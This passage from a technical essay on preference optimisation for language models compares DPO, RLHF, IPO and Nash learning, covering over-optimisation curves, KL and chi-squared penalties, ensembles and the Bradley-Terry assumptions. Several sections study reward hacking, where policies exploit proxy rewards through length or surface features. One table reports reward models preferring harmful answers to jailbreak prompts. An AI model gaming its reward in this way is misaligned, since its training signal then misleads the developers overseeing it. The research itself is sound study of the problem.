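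*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes another criterion for choosing pairs when the answers come from a different policy. It selects pairs whose DPO update points in roughly the same direction as an estimate of the gradient that would raise the user's expected satisfaction. The paper acknowledges that this selection biases the estimate, so training improves a somewhat different objective from the original.

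The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes a simpler method. The developers sampled four answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model they were about to train. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers for helpfulness or safety, and the developers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They dropped a pair if one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to prefer a certain length. This is still offline DPO, and the developers have to generate the answers only once. But the answers come from the starting model, as in the offline data that worked best for Tang and colleagues.

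## Over-optimisation under each loss

Two-stage RLHF trains the policy on the reward model's score, and DPO trains it on the preference loss. Both objectives are learned substitutes for what labellers want, and they are most accurate for answers like those in the dataset. As the policy moves away from those answers, its output often improves for a while and then gets worse, even though the learned objective is still improving.

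Measuring a policy's true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by choosing the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. The difference between the proxy and gold scores shows how far the policy has exploited the proxy's errors.

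This design captures the difference between a reward model and its labeller, but not the difference between a labeller's choices and what people want. The gold and proxy models were both built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that a human would notice.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies with both PPO and best-of-N sampling. They ran PPO without a KL penalty in most experiments, so that the penalty wouldn't limit how far the policy moved. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model's weights, but picking the highest-scoring of N answers still changes the distribution of answers. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000.

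Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and shift the gold scores so that the original policy averages zero. These formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − bd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b differ for each method and each reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

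Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b × e^(a/b − 1). The table uses made-up constants, with a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, and a = 0.7 and b = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
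|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.18 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 36.6 | 6.05 | – | 1.51 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.24 |
| 270 | 16.4 | – | 0 |

With these constants, best-of-N peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt. As in the experiments, PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the answers and to over-optimise, and it reaches a higher peak.

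One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on a single prompt fluctuate, though, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

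The same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward any method can reach at a given KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, and these changes add to the divergence.

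### Reward-model size and data

Larger reward models delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, while b fell steadily as size increased. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so small changes in b have a large effect. If b falls from 0.25 to 0.20 in the example, the peak moves from 37 to 148 nats and its height rises from 1.5 to 2.4.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data helped much less than collecting more. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

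Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. It started with better answers and gained less from training, but answer quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two sizes are thin evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, a developer could use the peak found with a small policy as a guide for a large one.

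Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and tested it on newer models. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The data came from 1,000 prompts with 600 answers each, which made up to 300,000 pairs. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most

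σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In the theory, the rewards of different answers are independent, so the data say nothing about any other answer, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those it has information about.

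With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support 5.3 nats of divergence and a gain of at most 3.3. A million comparisons support 9.9 nats and a gain of at most 4.5, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%. The theory represents only crudely, through p, how real reward models generalise from one answer to another, but a curve of this shape still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. Aouad and colleagues optimised with best-of-N and by reweighting the reference policy's answers. PPO uses more KL divergence for the same gain, so their limits in nats don't carry over directly to it.

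### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies also improve and then get worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses; the SLiC loss is zero once the chosen answer is ahead by a fixed margin. For each model and loss, they used seven values of β to get seven KL budgets. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

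For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. In the runs with the widest KL budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant of the three losses, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-N sampling, did about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

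In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measured how bad the decline can get by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on the same task. The table shows win rates against a fixed baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

| DPO setting | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| β = 0.005 | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

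Even at the first setting, which is standard, a second pass over the training data harmed the model. With β ten times smaller, a single pass ruined it.

The timing of over-optimisation varies between set-ups. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained newer 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. With DPO, the win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. None of these studies shows whether DPO over-optimises sooner than PPO, because they differ in models, data and measures of quality, and because KL divergence isn't a fair scale for comparing different methods.

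### Answers nobody compared

A prompt with 1,000 possible answers has 999 independent reward gaps, and one preference pair gives information about only one of them. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as a regression with a column for each possible prompt-answer pair and a row for each comparison. There are far more columns than rows, so the policy can change in many ways without changing the loss. Some of the policies with the same loss mostly give answers outside the dataset, as in the three-answer examples of Xu and colleagues and of Song and colleagues.

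Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. They fine-tuned it on three paths, then trained it on one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths that were in neither dataset. DPO's results differed noticeably between repeated runs, as one would expect when many policies have the same loss.

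A reward model has the same gaps in what it has learned, but PPO samples answers and reinforces those with high scores, so it tends to reinforce answers that the reward model overrates. If 1,000 answers are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be too high by about 3.2 on average.

Random errors of this kind can't by themselves explain why quality falls. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, an answer with score s has an average true reward of

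s × Var(true reward)/[Var(true reward) + Var(error)].

When the two variances are equal, a score of 2 means a true reward of 1 on average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to patterns that hold within the training data and fail outside it.

Length is the best-known example. If longer answers in the dataset tend to be better, a reward model can learn to favour length itself, and the policy then writes longer and longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues found the same tendency in DPO. Length alone predicted an answer's implicit reward most strongly for the smallest model and for small KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature available. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and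 KL divergence but did not prevent the decline, so length can't be the only feature involved.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an extreme example with a model trained for legal reasoning. The proxy reward was based on surface features of the answers, and training increased these features until the answers reached the token limit. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Because the proxy was not learned from preferences, the result is little evidence of how often learned reward models fail this badly.

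### How well the KL penalty protects

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the learned reward is accurate. But the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β), so a small error in the score can greatly change an answer's weight. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the answer's weight is 148 times too large when β is 0.1, and 22,000 times too large when β is 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward grows exponentially with both the size of the error and 1/β.

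In the PPO experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a run without a penalty reached the same scores before going on to worse ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The result is compatible with the dialogue experiments of Xu and colleagues, in which a small penalty slightly improved the final score, because stopping nearer the peak would also improve it.

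*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one answer in a million has a score of 1,000 by mistake. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by 10, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If one answer in a trillion has a mistaken score of a million, giving such answers once in 100,000 tries achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and true quality stays the same.

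If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, lowering the penalty's weight β keeps improving the true reward. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Giving the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. These results make the worst case unlikely for those models, and limiting the range of the scores rules it out. The independence assumption is harder to defend, because a bias towards length, for instance, produces larger errors on longer answers.

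### A penalty on squared ratios

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a stricter one. Write t for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = ½ Σ π_ref(y|x)(t − 1)², summed over all answers y.

Squaring the ratio heavily penalises turning a rare answer into a common one. In both heavy-tailed examples above, the chi-squared divergence is about 50, although the KL divergence is tiny. The chi-squared divergence also measures risk directly, because, ignoring constants, the average error in reward gaps on the policy's answers is at most √(1 + χ²) times the typical error on the reference policy's answers.

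χPO is DPO with t + log t in place of log t, which corresponds to penalising both divergences. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy make an answer up to about e^(R/β) times more likely. With both penalties, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

In the paper's example of this effect, there are four answers, two so rare that the dataset may contain neither. Either rare answer could then be the good one, and the learned reward may be higher for the wrong one. The last two rows give the optimal policies for that mistaken reward with β = 0.1.

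| | Decent answer | Rare good answer | Rare bad answer | Common bad answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| KL penalty (DPO) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Both penalties (χPO) | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

With the same wrong reward, DPO almost always gives the bad answer, while χPO still improves on the reference policy. In this small case, raising β to 0.5 would fix DPO's failure and give it an average reward of 0.33. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which DPO does poorly at every value of β.

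χPO can provably compete with any policy whose answers the dataset covers well, whereas the guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy it might learn. In the summarisation experiment, χPO greatly reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Its win rates after one, two and four passes were 56.5%, 56.1% and 48.0% with β = 0.05, and 50.6%, 52.8% and 51.6% with β = 0.005. After one pass at the standard β, its lead over DPO was within the margin of error, which fits the results of Pipano and colleagues, where χPO helped only after repeated passes.

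### Defences on each route

| Defence | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter penalty | Raise β, or subtract a chi-squared penalty from the reward | Raise β, or use χPO |
| Ensemble | Score each answer with several reward models | Train several policies and favour answers on which they agree |
| Fresh labels | Label new answers and retrain the reward model | Label new answers and add the pairs to the data |
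| Early stopping | Judge the answers that PPO already writes | Generate answers specially for the check |

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces over-optimisation to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If four models have independent errors of about 0.5, the error in their average is typically about 0.25. With β = 0.1, the factor by which an overrated answer is overweighted then falls from 148 to 12. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with unbiased errors, training on the average of more and more reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward. Adding models doesn't remove errors they all share, so if every model scores long answers too highly, the average does too. Each extra reward model also takes memory and computation during training.

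Barla and colleagues developed PEPO, an ensemble method for DPO. It splits the preference pairs into parts and trains a separate small set of add-on weights on each part, using a slightly more cautious DPO loss. It then bases each answer's probability on the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives it. Suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Leaving out a correction factor, the lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second answer becomes the most likely because it is fairly likely under both policies, while the first and third are each likely under only one.

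Unlike χPO, PEPO does not rely on the reference policy being close to the source of the dataset's answers. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models, including GPT-4. After training on UltraFeedback with PEPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its starting version in 76.1% of comparisons, and Mistral 7B did so in 87.2%. The figures for χPO were 70.7% and 82.8%, and those for DPO with an added fine-tuning loss were 69.7% and 72.4%. Each method was judged at its best point in training, so the comparison does not reflect how hard that point is to find.

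With two or three policies in the ensemble, PEPO's win rates levelled off instead of falling. Larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each policy had less data. The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers with a separate parameter for each entry, which is very different from a language model. PEPO also has to run several policies whenever it generates text, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further.

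Fresh labels correct errors in the region the policy has reached. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, every round adds (d/k)[a − b log(d/k)]. The total is

d(a − b log d + b log k),

so relabelling adds bd log k to the final score. Four rounds bring twice the benefit of two, and it takes sixteen to double it again. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances simply add up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments with the same general pattern, in which retraining on updated human feedback slowed over-optimisation but each round helped less than the one before.

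Early stopping is the easiest defence if the developer can tell when answer quality peaks. The proxy score is no guide, because it keeps rising after the peak, and DPO's own statistics are no better. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship, among models of the same size, between a policy's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy on preference pairs. Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest evaluation loss selected a worse policy than was available at other points in training. The developer therefore has to sample answers at regular intervals and have people, or a judge that played no part in training, compare them.

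## What each loss assumes about human preferences

Fresh labels and early stopping limit the damage from errors in a learned reward, but they don't help if no reward function could describe the labellers' choices. Each training method makes its own assumptions about those choices. The table includes identity preference optimisation (IPO) and Nash learning, two alternatives that avoid the Bradley-Terry model.

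| Method | Assumption about preferences | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model loss | One score per answer explains every vote share through the logistic function | A network that can represent the scores |
| Policy-gradient objective | A higher average reward means a better policy | A reward function from any source |
| DPO | Same as the reward-model loss | A policy that can represent the optimum |
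| IPO | A higher win rate against a fixed set of answers means a better policy | A policy that can represent the optimum |
| Nash learning | A good policy is one that no other policy beats | A model that predicts the vote between any two answers |

When the policy can't represent the optimum, DPO can learn some preferences at the expense of others, a failure that Gopalan and colleagues described. A more flexible policy would solve that problem, but not problems that come from the preferences themselves.

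PPO and its relatives accept any reward function, but they assume that its average is worth maximising. Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds of winning a vote, and it isn't obvious what their average means. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, as before. A policy that gives A or C with equal probability has the same average reward as one that always gives B, but which policy people prefer depends on what they compare it with. Against C, the mixed policy wins 31% of votes and B wins 27%. Against A, the mixed policy wins 69% and B wins 73%.

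### A consistent order is not enough

Zeng and colleagues name two conditions for describing preferences with a reward function. Completeness means that people can compare any two answers. Transitivity means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function puts the answers in the right order if and only if preferences are transitive.

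The Bradley-Terry model makes a stronger assumption, because its scores must also reproduce the size of each majority. It sets the log-odds of a vote share p, log[p/(1 − p)], equal to the difference between two scores, so log-odds must add up across pairs. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each pair has log-odds of about 0.85. A and C must therefore have log-odds of about 1.69, which means that A beats C about 84.5% of the time. If people actually choose A over C 70% of the time, no scores fit all three pairs, even though the order is consistent.

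The table shows the closest Bradley-Terry fit to three sets of votes, with every pair compared equally often. The fourth column is the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The last column is the fit's average loss per pair minus that of a model that predicts the true vote shares.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of log-odds | Shares predicted by the best fit | Extra loss |
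|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 0 | 70%, 70%, 84.5% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 64%, 64%, 76% | 0.008 |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | 2.08 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.057 |

Votes like those in the second row can arise even if every labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose half the labellers see a gap of 2 between neighbouring answers, and the other half see no difference and choose at random. As a group, they choose A over B, and B over C, 69% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those figures imply that the group should choose A over C 83% of the time, but it does so only 74% of the time.

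The third row is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Three people with consistent preferences are enough to produce one. If they rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each answer beats the next by two votes to one. A reward model can do no better than give all three answers the same score.

### An error that a larger network cannot remove

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. They draw three answers to a prompt at random, add the log-odds around the triangle, square the total and average the result over many draws. This average, called the triangle-curl, is zero if and only if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

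They then prove that the lowest extra loss DPO can reach is at most

approximation error + triangle-curl/24.

The approximation error measures how well the network can represent the best available scores, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The triangle-curl stays the same because it depends only on the preferences. In the cyclic example, the triangle-curl is 0.96, which limits the extra loss to at most 0.040 for a perfect network. The actual extra loss is 0.038, if randomly drawn pairs of identical answers are counted as having no loss.

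If all true and predicted vote shares lie between δ and 1 − δ, as Wills and colleagues assume, the extra loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, however large the network is. Some error must therefore remain whenever the triangle-curl is above zero, which the upper limit alone doesn't prove. The lower limit can be far below the upper one; for δ = 0.1, it is 1/25 as large. The argument uses only differences between scores, so it also applies to a reward model trained with the same loss.

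Extra loss doesn't always mean wrong decisions. Wills and colleagues also measure accuracy, which is how often the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's is higher after training than under the reference policy. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × extra loss), which is 13 percentage points for the votes in the second row. The actual shortfall there is zero, because the fit still ranks A above B and B above C.

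A network that represents answers in more detail may even reveal more contradictions. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split the extra loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from answers that the network can't tell apart, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no scores can fit. In the cyclic example, the extra loss of 0.057 is all embedding loss if the network represents A and C identically, and all agreement cost if it can distinguish all three answers.

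Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off in ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and votes on chatbot answers. As they added dimensions to the representation, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest with an intermediate number of dimensions. With a perfect fit, adding dimensions couldn't increase the total, because the model wouldn't have to use them, so the increase must come partly from how the scores were fitted. The result is better evidence that added detail doesn't resolve disagreement than that developers should use simpler representations.

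### Pooling people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but for the others the information may be vital. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users gain 1 unit of satisfaction from an answer that leaves the grant out, and 20% gain 10 units from one that includes it. Including the grant then gives an average of 2 units per user, and leaving it out gives 0.8.

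If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the answer that doesn't mention the grant wins 80% of the votes, and the reward model scores it 1.39 higher. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, both DPO and two-stage RLHF would produce a model that mentions the grant only 6% of the time. The votes record which answer each user prefers but not how much it matters to them.

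With more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers the dataset compares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average share of votes against the others. If 60% of labellers rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A, the loss ranks B first, with an average share of 70% to A's 60%, even though most labellers prefer A.

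| Pair | Votes | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A wins an average of 60% of its votes, B 70% and C 20%, so B gets the highest score although most labellers prefer A to both of the others. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But if the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have scored highest, even though the labellers' opinions of A and B would have been the same.

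Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 60% group pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, and A would come first with 60%.

Pooling does less harm when the disagreement is random. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people's satisfaction varies in the same way for every answer, and independently between answers, the learned scores rank answers by average satisfaction. They also prove that without this condition, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This weakens the case for maximising the average of a learned reward, because the scores may not measure average satisfaction.

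They also tested pooling with Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which some labels are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
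| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the reward model predicted a range of possible scores for each answer, and the researchers used a value near the bottom of that range. If some labels favour an answer and others count against it, the range is wide and the value near the bottom is low. Using this value nearly halved the rate of harmful choices, without the model being given the kind of label each pair had. The experiment tested only the reward models, not policies trained on them.

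### How much average satisfaction pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated the worst case. They assume that each person's satisfaction with an answer, or utility, lies between 0 and 1, and that the probability of someone choosing one answer over another is σ(c × utility gap), where c sets how reliably choices reflect utilities. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, so 1 is perfect.

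Some loss of average utility is unavoidable. Suppose c is 10, and 4.8% of people have a utility of 1 for a special answer and 0 for all others. Everyone else has a utility of 0.01 for each ordinary answer and 0 for the special one. The special answer has five times the average utility of any other, yet people split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair, because the logistic function flattens out and a utility gap 100 times as large has only about 20 times the effect on a vote. If each person makes one comparison, no method can identify the special answer, and none can guarantee a distortion below about 5 when there are many answers.

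Nash learning achieves this best possible guarantee. The distortion of two-stage RLHF is at most 25 for c = 10 without a limit on KL divergence, but it can grow exponentially with c when there is a limit. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis, which allows the policy to be any distribution over answers.

In the exponential case, almost everyone assigns a popular answer a utility of 1, a modest answer 0.1 and a niche answer 0. One person in 5,000 assigns the niche answer 1 and the other two 0. With c = 10, the niche answer beats the popular one in 0.025% of votes, and the modest answer beats it in 0.022%. If nearly all comparisons involve the popular answer, the niche answer therefore scores higher than the modest one, although its average utility is 500 times lower. This ranking does no harm if the policy can give the popular answer. But if the reference policy almost never gives it,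 the limit on KL divergence leaves the policy with the other two, and training favours the niche one.

Such a case arises only when the answers in the dataset are very different from those the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the distortion can get when the reference policy wrote the answers itself. That is another reason to collect comparisons of the model's own answers.

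### IPO and unanimous labels

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) points out that two-stage RLHF makes two approximations. It replaces comparisons with a score for each answer, and it relies on the reward model to score answers that are not in the data. DPO avoids only the second, so the paper proposes IPO to avoid both.

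Their main objection to DPO concerns pairs on which all the labels agree, which includes every pair with only one label. If a share p of labellers choose one answer, DPO's target for the gap between the two answers' log-ratios is log[p/(1 − p)]/β. When p is 100%, this target is infinite for any positive β, so β affects only how fast the gap grows.

Two-stage RLHF has some protection because stopping reward-model training early keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty works as intended. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the reward model as a source of regularisation that DPO removes.

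IPO maximises the policy's average win rate against a fixed set of answers, minus the usual KL penalty. The optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(win rate of y/β) / Z.

This is the familiar formula with a win rate in place of the reward. A win rate can't exceed 1, so unanimous votes no longer produce infinite rewards. The corresponding loss for a preference pair is

L = (h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. DPO keeps pushing h upwards, while IPO pushes it back down if it exceeds 1/(2β). When labellers disagree, the average loss is lowest at h = (p − 0.5)/β. The table compares the two targets for β = 0.1.

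| Share choosing the first answer | DPO target for h | IPO target for h |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 5.0 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

The same β therefore keeps an IPO policy much closer to the reference, so a fair comparison requires tuning β separately for each loss.

IPO doesn't solve the problem of pooled disagreement. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), IPO's implied reward for an answer is its average win rate against answers from the reference policy. This is a Borda count weighted by how often the reference policy gives each answer. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, IPO would also favour B if the reference policy gave the three answers equally often.

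IPO also does not directly limit the policy's distance from the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers in a pair, so likelihood displacement remains possible. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the finite target can also leave a ranking unchanged. For example, if β = 0.1 and the reference policy's log-probability is 6 higher for the rejected answer than for the chosen one, perfect training reduces the gap by 5, to 1, and the rejected answer is still e, or about 2.7, times as likely.

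The evidence that IPO helps is limited. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* reports better results than DPO on illustrative examples. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic test in which IPO avoided DPO's overfitting. On real summaries, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found IPO more resistant to over-optimisation than DPO. Their result fits the argument about β, but it doesn't show that the best IPO policy is better than the best DPO policy.

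### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces scores with a preference model that takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers the first. Training then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy is rewarded for its win rate and penalised for its KL divergence from the reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty guarantees exactly one equilibrium.

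Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest Borda count, so a reward model scores it highest, but a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and any opponent wins half the votes against it.

In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, the equilibrium policy always gives A, whether or not C is in the dataset, so an irrelevant answer no longer affects the result. But Nash learning guarantees a policy that wins votes, which is not necessarily fairer to minorities. Here, 40% of people always get the answer they like least, whereas the Borda count chose one that nobody ranked last.

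Nash learning also takes more computation. A reward model can score eight answers by reading each once, while comparing every pair takes 28 evaluations of two answers each. The opponent also has to generate answers, and it changes during training. In the original algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the initial one, so both models have to run to generate its answers. A variant called Nash-EMA instead uses a moving average of the policy's past parameters. The published experiments used a text summarisation task, so they are weak evidence of the benefit for a general chatbot.

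IPO is a simpler way to reach an equilibrium. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes a proof that minimising the IPO loss on fresh pairs from the policy is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. A developer who already runs online DPO could switch to this method by changing the loss and labelling the pairs with a preference model. The preference model would still learn from a limited set of comparisons, so the policy could exploit its errors too.

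### Bradley-Terry as a way of ranking answers

A developer may not need an accurate model of how people choose. For many purposes, better answers only need to get higher scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss often achieves this even when its predicted vote shares are wrong. For example, if 70% of voters prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can match all three shares, but the fitted scores still rank A first, B second and C third.

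*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a condition under which the model is exact. For each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers must be drawn independently, each from its own distribution. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the chosen distribution to its probability under the rejected one. Developers can meet this condition by taking chosen answers from a good language model and rejected answers from a worse one. Pairs in which one answer is an edit of the other, like some of those used for Llama 3, violate the condition, so the model may not fit them.

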